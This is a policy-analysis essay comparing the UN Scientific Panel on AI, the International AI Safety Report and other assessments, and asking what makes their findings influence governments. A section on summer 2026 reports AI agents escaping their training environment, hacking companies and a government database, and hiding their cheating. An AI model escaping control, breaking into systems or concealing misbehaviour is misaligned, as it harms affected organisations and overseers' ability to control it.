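| | UN report proposed in 2024 | Separate report proposed in 2024 | UN Panel as founded | Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text | Scientists and governments together | Independent scientists | Forty appointed experts | Bengio, after comments from government nominees |
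| Subject | A wide range of AI issues | Risks of advanced AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| How often | Every few years | Every year | Every year, plus thematic briefs | About every year, plus updates |

Governments can nominate candidates for the UN Panel, question the co-chairs at informal meetings of the Assembly up to twice a year, and discuss the finished report at the Global Dialogue. The resolution gives them no right to comment on drafts. By contrast, the roughly 30 governments behind the Safety Report each have a nominee who reads drafts. If the Harvard team was right that officials learn most from the process, the UN Panel has given up a good deal of influence to protect its independence.

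Rich and poor countries disagreed about this choice. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel to guide its administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. He says rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but his account fits the speeches in the Assembly, where the EU stressed scientific independence and the developing countries stressed "meaningful participation".

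The results so far support only part of the 2024 prediction. Pouget and colleagues did not expect a UN body to be fast, but the UN Panel has been. However, they had in mind a body whose text governments would negotiate. The Panel has achieved its speed and diverse membership partly by doing without government involvement and, for now, extensive outside review, so their general claim that one body cannot have everything holds up well.

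However, the panel has not diluted its material on risk. The members' executive summary warns of catastrophic outcomes, and some critics complain that the members gave the most advanced systems too much attention. Bengio's role as co-chair may be one reason, and a different co-chair might allow the dilution that Pouget and colleagues feared.

### A conference instead of a panel

Another proposal would leave the job to scientists. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, argues that the leading AI research conference should organise agreement among researchers on questions that matter for policy. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. He considers the Safety Report the best available summary, but would not add consensus-building to it because it already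 takes more than a hundred people many months. He rejects the AI summits as too political, contrasting Kamala Harris's 2023 speech on the full range of AI risks with JD Vance's dismissal of the subject in 2025.

Bommasani believes no other event could bring AI researchers together as well, or represent them with as much authority, as NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He suggests starting with pilot projects that borrow from the IPCC. Researchers would reach agreement through discussion rather than voting, describe uncertainty in standard terms, and record minority views where they could not agree.

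Bommasani says a consensus process must be legitimate, meaning that participants should be scientists and that scientists should find it easy to take part. The Harvard team's definition also includes the people the assessment affects. A process could satisfy every researcher at NeurIPS and still look to an official in Nairobi like a decision made by foreigners, many of them company employees. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS relies heavily on industry money and that visa problems keep some researchers away. He thinks the organisers could manage industry influence as they already manage conflicts of interest in peer review, but the review of a paper rarely affects how a whole industry is regulated.

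The conference might work better as a supplement. If several thousand researchers had debated a question and recorded where they agreed, the UN Panel or the Safety Report's writers could cite the result, and readers would have more reason to believe it. Bommasani wrote before the UN Panel existed. In a footnote added later, he declined to discuss it because its function was still unclear and President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 had put its role in doubt.

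### The dispute over independence

Oweke reports that nearly every government wanted to protect the UN Panel from large technology companies. Yet four of the forty members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Excluding them would have deprived the UN Panel of some knowledge of how companies build and test advanced models, and four people cannot outvote the other 36. But they may know more than their colleagues about a technical point, which can give them more influence in a discussion than their votes would. Readers therefore need to know which members helped write what.

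The resolution requires members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their term. These disclosures do not have to be published, but donors' voluntary contributions must be made public. The report lists the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector.

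A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden responded with *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the donors' names appear without amounts or conditions and that readers cannot see members' interests. They say that this is not evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the integrity of the prominent members. Virginia Dignum discloses that she served on the advisory body that proposed the UN Panel, which gives her an interest in its success and perhaps in seeing it follow the original plan.

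The complaint about conflicts of interest is the most convincing, because other scientific bodies have dealt with the problem. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN Panel adopt the most open of these approaches and set up a standing committee that could exclude members from discussions in which they have a stake.

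They also accuse the members of smoothing over disagreement. The members describe their mandate as including documenting disagreements among scientists, but they present their report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. On catastrophic risk, the Safety Report records widely differing expert opinions, while the UN Panel's executive summary does not indicate how many members think such an outcome likely, which an official would want to know. The members may have run out of time, since recording a disagreement accurately can take longer than finding a sentence everyone can accept.

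Tucker and colleagues also object that the members warn against relying on developers' tests of their own models, then base claims about AI's progress on test scores and similar evidence from developers or people close to them. The members could hardly leave this evidence out, because companies know the most about their systems. The members' chart of test scores also uses data compiled by an outside research group, Epoch AI. But Tucker and colleagues ask the members only to explain how they weigh such evidence, which would be easy to do.

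Tucker and colleagues also question the choice of subjects. They think the members put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, without explaining why, and they point out that this emphasis matches some prominent members' own research. Even a report that covers seven domains can therefore draw the same criticism as the narrower Safety Report. They propose publishing the method for choosing topics, which would still leave the choice to the members.

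The critic Eryk Salvaggio objects to the UN Panel's definition of AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he traces how official definitions have gradually removed human designers, including the OECD's decision in 2023 to drop the words "human-defined". The Panel's definition omits objectives and describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio acknowledges that the Panel's members state elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, but he worries that policymakers will copy the definition without the rest. Legislators did copy the OECD's definition, but unlike the Panel's, it was written for that purpose.

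### Who runs the secretariat

According to the *FAQ*, the panel's secretariat is coordinated by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for technology, and his office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). It also includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Tucker and colleagues also place the secretariat within ODET, but Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust it to ODET and hoped to draw on many UN agencies. The resolution names no office to run it and requests that Guterres use staff from across the UN system.

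This arrangement matters because ODET also works on policy. In November 2026, Gill was promoting Guterres's proposal for an international framework to manage AI risks while coordinating the staff of a scientific body that must not prescribe policy. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. A partial one already exists, since three people from the United Nations University who helped edit and draft the report answered to the UN Panel on its content. According to the *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the findings. These rules are sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether everyone follows them.

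The UN Panel does not appear to have published its members' declarations, the procedures that Britain requested or a detailed reply to its critics. In a September 2026 press release, it repeated the assurances about its secretariat. Later that week, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after an investigation into links between the UN Panel and people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. This acknowledgement makes the absence of published declarations harder to defend.

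These gaps could reduce both credibility and legitimacy, since suspicion of company influence affects trust in the findings and in the process. No government is known to have rejected the report because of them. The United States, the clearest opponent, had settled its position before any of these complaints arose.

### Geneva, New York and Bridgetown

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report came out. Guterres had promoted the report as independent science "available to every government", in a statement quoted by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The resolution required the UN Panel to present its work in Geneva, so the presentation does not show that any government wanted it on the programme. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, only had to summarise the discussion, and governments did not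 have to agree on anything. The meeting is therefore evidence that the report was mentioned, but it could hardly have shown any greater influence on policy.

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents escaped the control of the people testing them. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an advance unedited version. Scientists can publish this quickly only if governments don't have to approve the text. But Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

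Gill said in November that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that session of the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The UN Panel deserves little credit for the increase, because the incident had been in the news for weeks and leaders had many other reasons to talk about AI.

The UN Panel published a second brief on 22 November, the day before Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It covered how countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. They can use existing systems, adapt openly available models with rented computing power and local data, or build smaller systems for particular tasks, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. This advice is much closer to what China and the developing countries had requested than anything in the Safety Report's 2026 edition, and a ministry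 deciding how to spend a small budget could use it. The members' claim that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" in this way is less convincing. A country that builds a small farming chatbot is still exposed to criminals who use other models, and the preliminary report itself describes the global South as especially vulnerable to misuse.

Before the summit, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that members of the UN Panel would attend and that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The United States was sending a senior diplomat despite its vote in February. Delegates were to discuss Guterres's risk-management framework, which Gill said was neither a treaty nor regulation. Afterwards, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded a call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister to control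 frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed that call. No published document appears to trace the call, or any decision in Bridgetown, to the UN Panel's findings.

It is too early to conclude much from this. Most governments have had no occasion to write a law or a budget since July, and the report they received was preliminary. The UN Panel has shown that it can publish in time for political meetings and choose subjects that poorer countries care about. It is still unknown whether officials in those countries find the work useful, because few have commented on it publicly.

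Better evidence should come in 2027. The UN Panel is due to present its next annual report in New York in May, and this time the Global Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. If the UN Panel's findings appear in that text, and drafts or speeches show how they got there, there would be a case for giving the UN Panel the middle grade of policy traction. The General Assembly can also decide whether to continue the UN Panel's mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, so governments will have to say publicly whether they want more of its work.

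## The cases compared, and rival explanations

The UN Panel is too new to settle much by itself, but comparing it with eight earlier pieces of work may reveal more. In the table below, the ratings of salience, credibility and legitimacy are based on what the main audience said or did apart from using the work, such as requesting it, voting on it or commenting on a pending bill. Where no such evidence has turned up, the entry is "unknown", even if it would be easy to guess.

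| Work and main audience | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Recommendations | Sponsor and timing | Highest traction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership reports, 2020–24; member governments | Low: powerful members wanted no policy advice | Unknown | Mixed: governments kept joining, but some felt the founders had control | Practical ones | Canada and France; few tied to a decision | Funding decisions, on the experts' own account |
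| OECD definition of AI, 2019 and 2023; lawmakers | High: lawmakers were already drafting definitions | Hardly applies | High: governments negotiated it | A text ready to adopt | OECD governments; revised during talks on the EU AI Act | Text of laws |
| US security commission, 2019–21; Congress | High: Congress asked for it | Unknown | High: committee leaders chose most members | Yes, in detail | Congress; before yearly defence bills | Text of laws |
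| OECD report for the G7, 2023; G7 governments | High: the G7 asked for it | Unknown | Unknown | Set out governments' own concerns | OECD; before the G7 agreed its principles | Framing |
| British frontier AI paper, 2023; foreign officials | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | More research only | Britain; a week before a summit | Mention |
| OECD report on future risks, 2024; governments | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | OECD; no particular decision pending | Unclear |
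| Safety Report, 2024–26; about 30 backing governments | Mixed: leaders promised to draw on it, but the Paris organisers had other priorities | Unknown, with no public objection | Enough for about 30 governments to send nominees | None | Britain; before yearly summits | Framing |
| California report, 2025; governor and legislators | High: the governor asked for it | High: both sides cited it before the vote | High: neither side attacked its authors | Principles, but no bill | Governor; while a bill was pending | Text of a law |
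| UN Panel report, 2026; all UN members | Probably high: it covers capacity-building, governments' first priority | Unknown | High for most: 117 to 2 in the vote on members | None | UN General Assembly; five days before a global meeting | Mention |

The UN Panel's salience rating is based on the consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Safety Report concentrates on dangers, so it suits campaigners and researchers better than it suits the average government.

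The Safety Report's grade for traction may be too low. Brookings also summarised a discussion among anonymous participants in July 2026, some of whom said that Chinese AI law contains the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. This division is distinctive enough to trace. If someone found it in a statute and drafting records confirmed its source, the report would deserve the highest grade, but the summary does not identify the law. Participants also said that California's incident reporting rules draw on both the state's own report and the Safety Report, which is consistent with the indirect route already described.

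California is the only case with direct evidence of what the audience thought of the science before it acted. The claim that an assessment needs a minimum of credibility has therefore hardly been tested in AI.

### What varies together

Three of the nine pieces of work clearly reached the text of laws: the OECD's definition, the US commission's recommendations and the California report. In each case lawmakers had a decision to make, the work gave them something specific to copy, and it came from a body that they or their government had set up or belonged to. Because all three advantages were present each time, these cases do not show which one mattered.

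The two OECD reports on risk are the closest comparison, because the same organisation published both, 14 months apart, on overlapping subjects. Only the 2023 report answered a request with a deadline, and it has the better record of shaping policy, so salience looks important here. But it also came out within a year of ChatGPT's release and relied heavily on the G7 governments' own answers, and either of these could explain the difference.

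The OECD's 2024 report and the first full Safety Report came out two months apart and dealt with similar risks. Only the OECD's report makes recommendations, but the Safety Report's influence on policy is better documented, so recommendations alone are not enough to make a report influential.

California's experts took their account of the science from the Safety Report, so the two reports are about equally credible on that subject. Legislators copied proposals only from the California report. Credibility cannot explain this, but other differences could. The California report made proposals, had the governor's support and appeared while a bill was pending.

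A clean comparison needs two assessments that differ in only one respect. Even with just seven factors (salience, credibility, legitimacy, recommendations, a powerful sponsor, a pending decision and a famous chair), each treated as present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The cases are also not independent, because several share experts and borrow from one another.

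The threshold condition is easier to test, since one clear exception would refute it, but none of the nine cases provides one. This only weakly supports the framework, because most of the evidence on credibility is missing and governments seldom admit to following advice they think is bad.

### A window opened by ChatGPT

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. People notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public moods change the politics. Policy changes when somebody joins the three during a "policy window", a short period opened by a crisis, a new government or a scheduled event such as a budget. Clark and colleagues cite this idea in their review of earlier research.

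Applied to AI, the timing explanation implies that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led governments to look for advice, and that they would have used almost any assessment that was ready. Uptake should then cluster in time, and even a badly designed assessment should be taken up if it appears when governments are looking for advice. The salience, credibility and legitimacy framework gives no reason to expect either pattern.

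*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 a month after it. The figures come from a hand-coded list covering 2015 to 2025, so they depend on what the coder counted, but coding choices alone are unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold rise. The list does not show whether regulators had read any assessment.

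An open policy window may also help people other than scientists. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, use Kingdon's scheme to treat ChatGPT as a "focusing event", something that suddenly draws attention to an issue. They argue that ChatGPT sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought that organisations worried about frontier AI had seen a window open and worked hard to use it, but that the window had been too small for their ambitions.

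ChatGPT cannot explain the US commission's success, because Congress had enacted many of the commission's recommendations almost two years before ChatGPT's release. Someone who favours Kingdon's explanation can fairly reply that the yearly defence bill is the kind of scheduled window he described, but then each success has its own window, which the analyst finds afterwards. Explaining SB 53 requires another window, since California passed it seven months after governments at the Paris summit had turned to other subjects.

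### A sponsor and a place at the summit

A government that pays for an assessment, supplies the staff and puts it on the programme of an international meeting can make sure other governments hear about it. If this explains the Safety Report's record, any competent report with the same British secretariat and the same place before the yearly summit would have done as well. The report should also lose influence if Britain loses interest, even if readers still think as highly of the science.

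The organisers did use the summits. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the findings would inform discussions in New Delhi. Few reports get an hour of a minister's time at a summit, but Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises an hour-long session there in which Bengio discussed this one with a panel that included Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, and Adam Beaumont, director of Britain's AI Security Institute.

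This kind of access seems to have brought the report attention but little else. The British frontier AI paper had the same sponsor and an even better place, at a summit the sponsor was hosting, but had almost no visible influence. RUSI notes that the Paris summit was meant to continue the work begun at Bletchley, yet its final statement does not mention the report that came out of Bletchley. The two documented changes of framing came from scientists meeting in Singapore and experts working for Newsom, not from summit delegates.

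Sponsorship probably matters more for keeping an assessment running than for its influence on policy. The Partnership lost staff because its funding was uncertain, while British civil servants helped produce five Safety Report publications in under two years. A report that nobody can afford to finish has no influence, but sponsorship does not explain why governments use some finished reports and ignore others.

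### A trusted network and a famous chair

The political scientist Peter Haas offered another explanation in a 1992 article on epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Officials facing an uncertain problem turn to these networks for advice, and some members take up official posts. Clark and colleagues similarly argue that after a crisis or a scientific breakthrough, national policymakers often seek out experts with good international contacts.

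On this explanation, influence comes more from people than from documents. If that is right, policy should change where members of the network hold posts, even if nobody there cites a report. The EU Code of Practice may be an example, because Bengio and Daniel Privitera helped to draft it and its safety chapter never mentions the Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani helped to write the Safety Report and then brought evidence from it into the California report.

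But Bengio also belonged to the Partnership and reviewed the British paper. Because he took part in both the unsuccessful and the successful projects, his involvement alone cannot explain the difference. The US commission and the OECD also got their wording into law without depending on this network of scientists.

Haas's definition also requires shared beliefs about causes, so knowing each other is not enough. The Safety Report's contributors as a whole hardly meet that requirement, since they include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree with many of their colleagues about how AI is likely to develop. The researchers who consider loss of control a serious danger might qualify. If they are the real source of influence, we would expect officials to adopt the findings they care about and pass over the rest, a prediction that could be tested.

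### Little competition

An assessment may also be influential because there are no others on the subject. Clark and colleagues suggest that influence depends on the "informational competition" an assessment faces, but they list this among their more speculative conclusions, which they based on only one or two cases.

If scarcity explains the Safety Report's record, governments should cite the next edition less, even if they think just as well of it, because they now have more alternatives. When Newsom's experts needed a summary of the science in early 2025, they had few to choose from. Governments can now also consult the UN Panel's work and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which scientists updated after a second conference in May to take account of autonomous agents and growing misuse.

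The test's result will be hard to interpret because these publications are not really rivals. The UN Panel and the Safety Report share a chair, and the first Singapore paper built on the Safety Report. Each publication may refer readers to the others, in which case more competition could increase citations rather than reduce them.

### Expertise as justification

The most cynical explanation comes from research on immigration policy. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), Christina Boswell argued that governments often value research for reasons other than what they can learn from it. Having its own experts can make a ministry look competent, and a respected study can support a position a minister has already taken. If governments use AI assessments this way, we would expect them to cite the assessments mostly in public, choose the findings that suit them and take little interest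 in details that nobody will notice.

California provides evidence for and against the explanation that policymakers use assessments as justification. The praise for the experts in SB 53's findings, the quotations at its signing and the removal of audits fit that explanation. But legislators also copied the report's three considerations for choosing a threshold into an instruction to a state department. Hardly any voters will read that clause, so whoever added it probably found the list useful.

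A politician who wants a justification still needs a report that other people respect. Newsom could not have reassured technology companies with a study that they considered rigged. Boswell's explanation and the framework may therefore both be right, with politics determining what a government wants to do and the three attributes determining which report it uses as support. In that case, what matters is how the people the politician has to persuade judge the report, and a researcher would need to ask them about it, not just Newsom's office.

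### Two cases that resist most explanations

Four of these five explanations do not easily account for the American refusal to back the 2026 Safety Report. The report had the same sponsor and chair as the previous edition, it too was timed to precede a summit, and competition had hardly grown.

The US government was still interested in some of the dangers that the Safety Report describes, so the policy window had not simply closed either. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in May 2026 China and the United States were preparing talks, and that the American side wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

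The US government opposed international control of AI. On 20 February 2026, 17 days after the report came out, Michael Kratsios declared in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already opposed international bodies creating frameworks for AI governance (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). Officials had settled their general position more than six months before the new edition appeared, so it was not a reaction to that edition.

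The Biden administration had also resisted a central role for the UN, as Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported, but it distinguished between international rules and an international summary of evidence. Its successor either did not make this distinction or did not consider it important. Boswell's account fits this case well, because a government has no use for expert support for a policy it rejects.

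The framework can describe the refusal as a failure of legitimacy, and we can test whether that description adds anything. American officials commented on drafts, so some of them knew the contents. If the administration considered the process illegitimate but its officials have since relied on the findings in their own work, the strict threshold condition is wrong. No public evidence shows whether they have done so.

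Governments' wish to share a definition with their trading partners explains the success of the OECD's definition better than any of the five explanations, although the talks on the AI Act also created an opportunity for it and it had few rivals. This motive applies only to instruments such as definitions, because exporters don't benefit when two governments share an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI.

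### The incidents of summer 2026

All these explanations concern assessments and the people around them, but governments may have learned more from watching what AI systems did. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists the events of that summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month, and later reports described models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acting outside the limits of their safety tests.

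AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

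The interim Safety Report had described loss of control more than two years before, but the Council held no such meeting until about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. This is fairly good evidence that the incidents did more than the assessments to put the subject on the agenda, much as an American heat wave helped draw attention to the Villach findings in 1988.

The evidence is not conclusive, because France might have called the meeting anyway. It had already hosted the Paris summit and, in June, had invited the heads of leading AI companies to meet G7 leaders in Évian. The United States also acted before the July attack. According to Brookings, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

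Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, spoke at the Council meeting, and nobody was better placed to promote an assessment. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* mentions neither report. He began with AI agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and hidden their cheating, then called for licensing of frontier AI and compulsory liability insurance. Neither group of scientists is allowed to recommend such measures in its reports. With a few minutes to persuade 15 governments, Bengio presumably thought recent events would impress them more than a review of the literature.

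One speech is weak evidence, and he did appeal to expert authority when he told sceptics that many independent experts had validated the accounts. His proposals may also have made it harder for governments to see him as a neutral summariser. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) introduced him as the UN Panel's co-chair before listing what he wanted governments to do.

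Governments still had to decide what the incidents meant, and an assessment could help them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief two days before the Council met, attributing the danger to a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel's members acknowledged that OpenAI had overlooked basic security, but were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

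Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected this emphasis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the members had chosen this incident out of so many, and argued that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary legal liability. A government that accepts the members' diagnosis will want new methods of training and control, while one that agrees with Tucker and colleagues will want to hold the company responsible. The two responses are compatible, but a ministry with limited time has to choose which to pursue first.

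There is little sign that the brief affected what governments said at the Council. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for Xinhua, summarised five governments' speeches:

- France wanted AI's capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them.
- Britain asked for transparency from companies and better protection against accidents.
- China wanted equal weight for development and security.
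- Russia said that each state should decide its own controls.
- The United States, through Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause.

None of the remarks in this summary refers to the brief, and the American and Chinese ones repeat familiar positions. The incidents also had limited effect. They got governments talking, but Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) still described the United States and China as divided over global guardrails. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that only the White House and its allies insisted that governments should not set ground rules.

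The clearest result that week was what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The deal's subject matches the events of the summer much more closely than it matches any assessment. But people had been preparing proposals for years. The OECD had already published agreed terms for AI incidents and a common format for reporting them, and at the Council Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all asked for shared ways to report incidents. This is close to Kingdon's account, in which specialists have solutions ready before most politicians have noticed the problem. We would need the negotiating drafts to know whether American and Chinese officials used any of these proposals.

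### Is timing already part of salience?

The definition of salience already includes timing, so a defender of the framework can answer much of this. On that definition, a policy window is just a period of high salience, and a pending bill, a summit deadline and an attack by AI agents all produce one.

The defence is right about the definition, and it has practical value, because organisers can plan around known deadlines, as the US commissioners did.

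But defending the framework this way lets it fit any outcome. Imagine that a government has ignored the Safety Report and then an AI agent attacks its hospitals. The defender can say that salience rose above the threshold if ministers start using the report, and that it was still too low if they don't, but nobody could have used the framework to forecast which they would do. A sponsor's support can likewise count as a source of legitimacy, a famous chair as a source of credibility, and a minister's need for justification as a kind of salience. No rival explanation can then beat the framework, because each has become a cause of one of its attributes.

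To recover a prediction, researchers would have to measure the rivals separately. Let *W* record whether a government faces a decision on a date known in advance, and *P* whether it already favours action. Let *S*, *C* and *L* be its ratings of an assessment's salience, credibility and legitimacy, with salience meaning only that officials think the findings relevant. The framework adds something to the political explanation only if

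*Pr(use | W, P, S, C, L) ≠ Pr(use | W, P).*

Among governments with the same deadlines and prior commitments, those that rate an assessment more highly should use it more often, and those that rate it below their threshold on any attribute should hardly use it at all. If the ratings make no difference within such a group, the deadlines and commitments explain the assessment's use.

### Studies that could decide

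The most direct study would begin before an assessment appears. The UN Panel's next annual report, due in May 2027, would suit this well. Researchers could interview officials in several dozen governments beforehand and ask separately about the fairness of the process, the relevance of the planned subjects and the reputation of the experts. They would also record each government's existing policy and any decisions due in the next two years. A short second interview just after publication would cover the findings. Later, coders who had not seen the interviews would search laws, strategies and speeches for signs that governments had used the report.

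Such a study would cast doubt on the framework's threshold for legitimacy if it found that a fair number of ministries called the process unfair in April and still built a policy on the findings in October. Boswell's explanation would gain support if uptake depended almost entirely on what each government had already wanted to do. The main difficulty is that officials may praise a UN body out of politeness, so the interviewers would have to promise anonymity.

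Text tracing avoids that problem because it relies on documents. Researchers would pair reports with similar subjects and dates, such as the OECD's report of November 2024 and the Safety Report of January 2025, and search later policy papers for distinctive phrases from each. "Evidence dilemma" would be a good phrase to follow. They would discard any wording already in circulation. This takes care, as the mutual borrowing between the EU and the OECD shows. Running the same search on papers written before either report would show how many matches arise by chance.

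If events drive the use of assessments, the incidents of 2026 should cause citations of the February 2026 Safety Report to jump after July, especially in countries where agents got into government systems, such as Australia. A steady rise from February would suggest that the report's use did not depend on the incidents. Text tracing would still miss officials who absorbed an idea and put it in other words, which is how the Harvard team thought much of the influence happens.

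An experiment could separate the three attributes, which the real cases never do. Officials would read a summary of evidence about an AI risk and decide whether to use it in advice to a minister. The researchers would randomly vary whether the summary addressed the minister's decision (salience), whether its methods were sound (credibility) and whether the affected countries had taken part (legitimacy), which gives eight versions. If each attribute adds the same amount to the chance that officials use the summary, a version with two attributes should get about two-thirds of the gain from having all three. If a summary must reach a threshold on every attribute, and the weak versions fall below it, a version with two should gain almost nothing.

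An experiment would probably overstate the importance of the attributes, because an official reading an invented summary doesn't face the pressure from a minister or a party line that exists in a working ministry. It could test whether thresholds exist, but the interviews would be needed to find out whether those thresholds still matter under political pressure.
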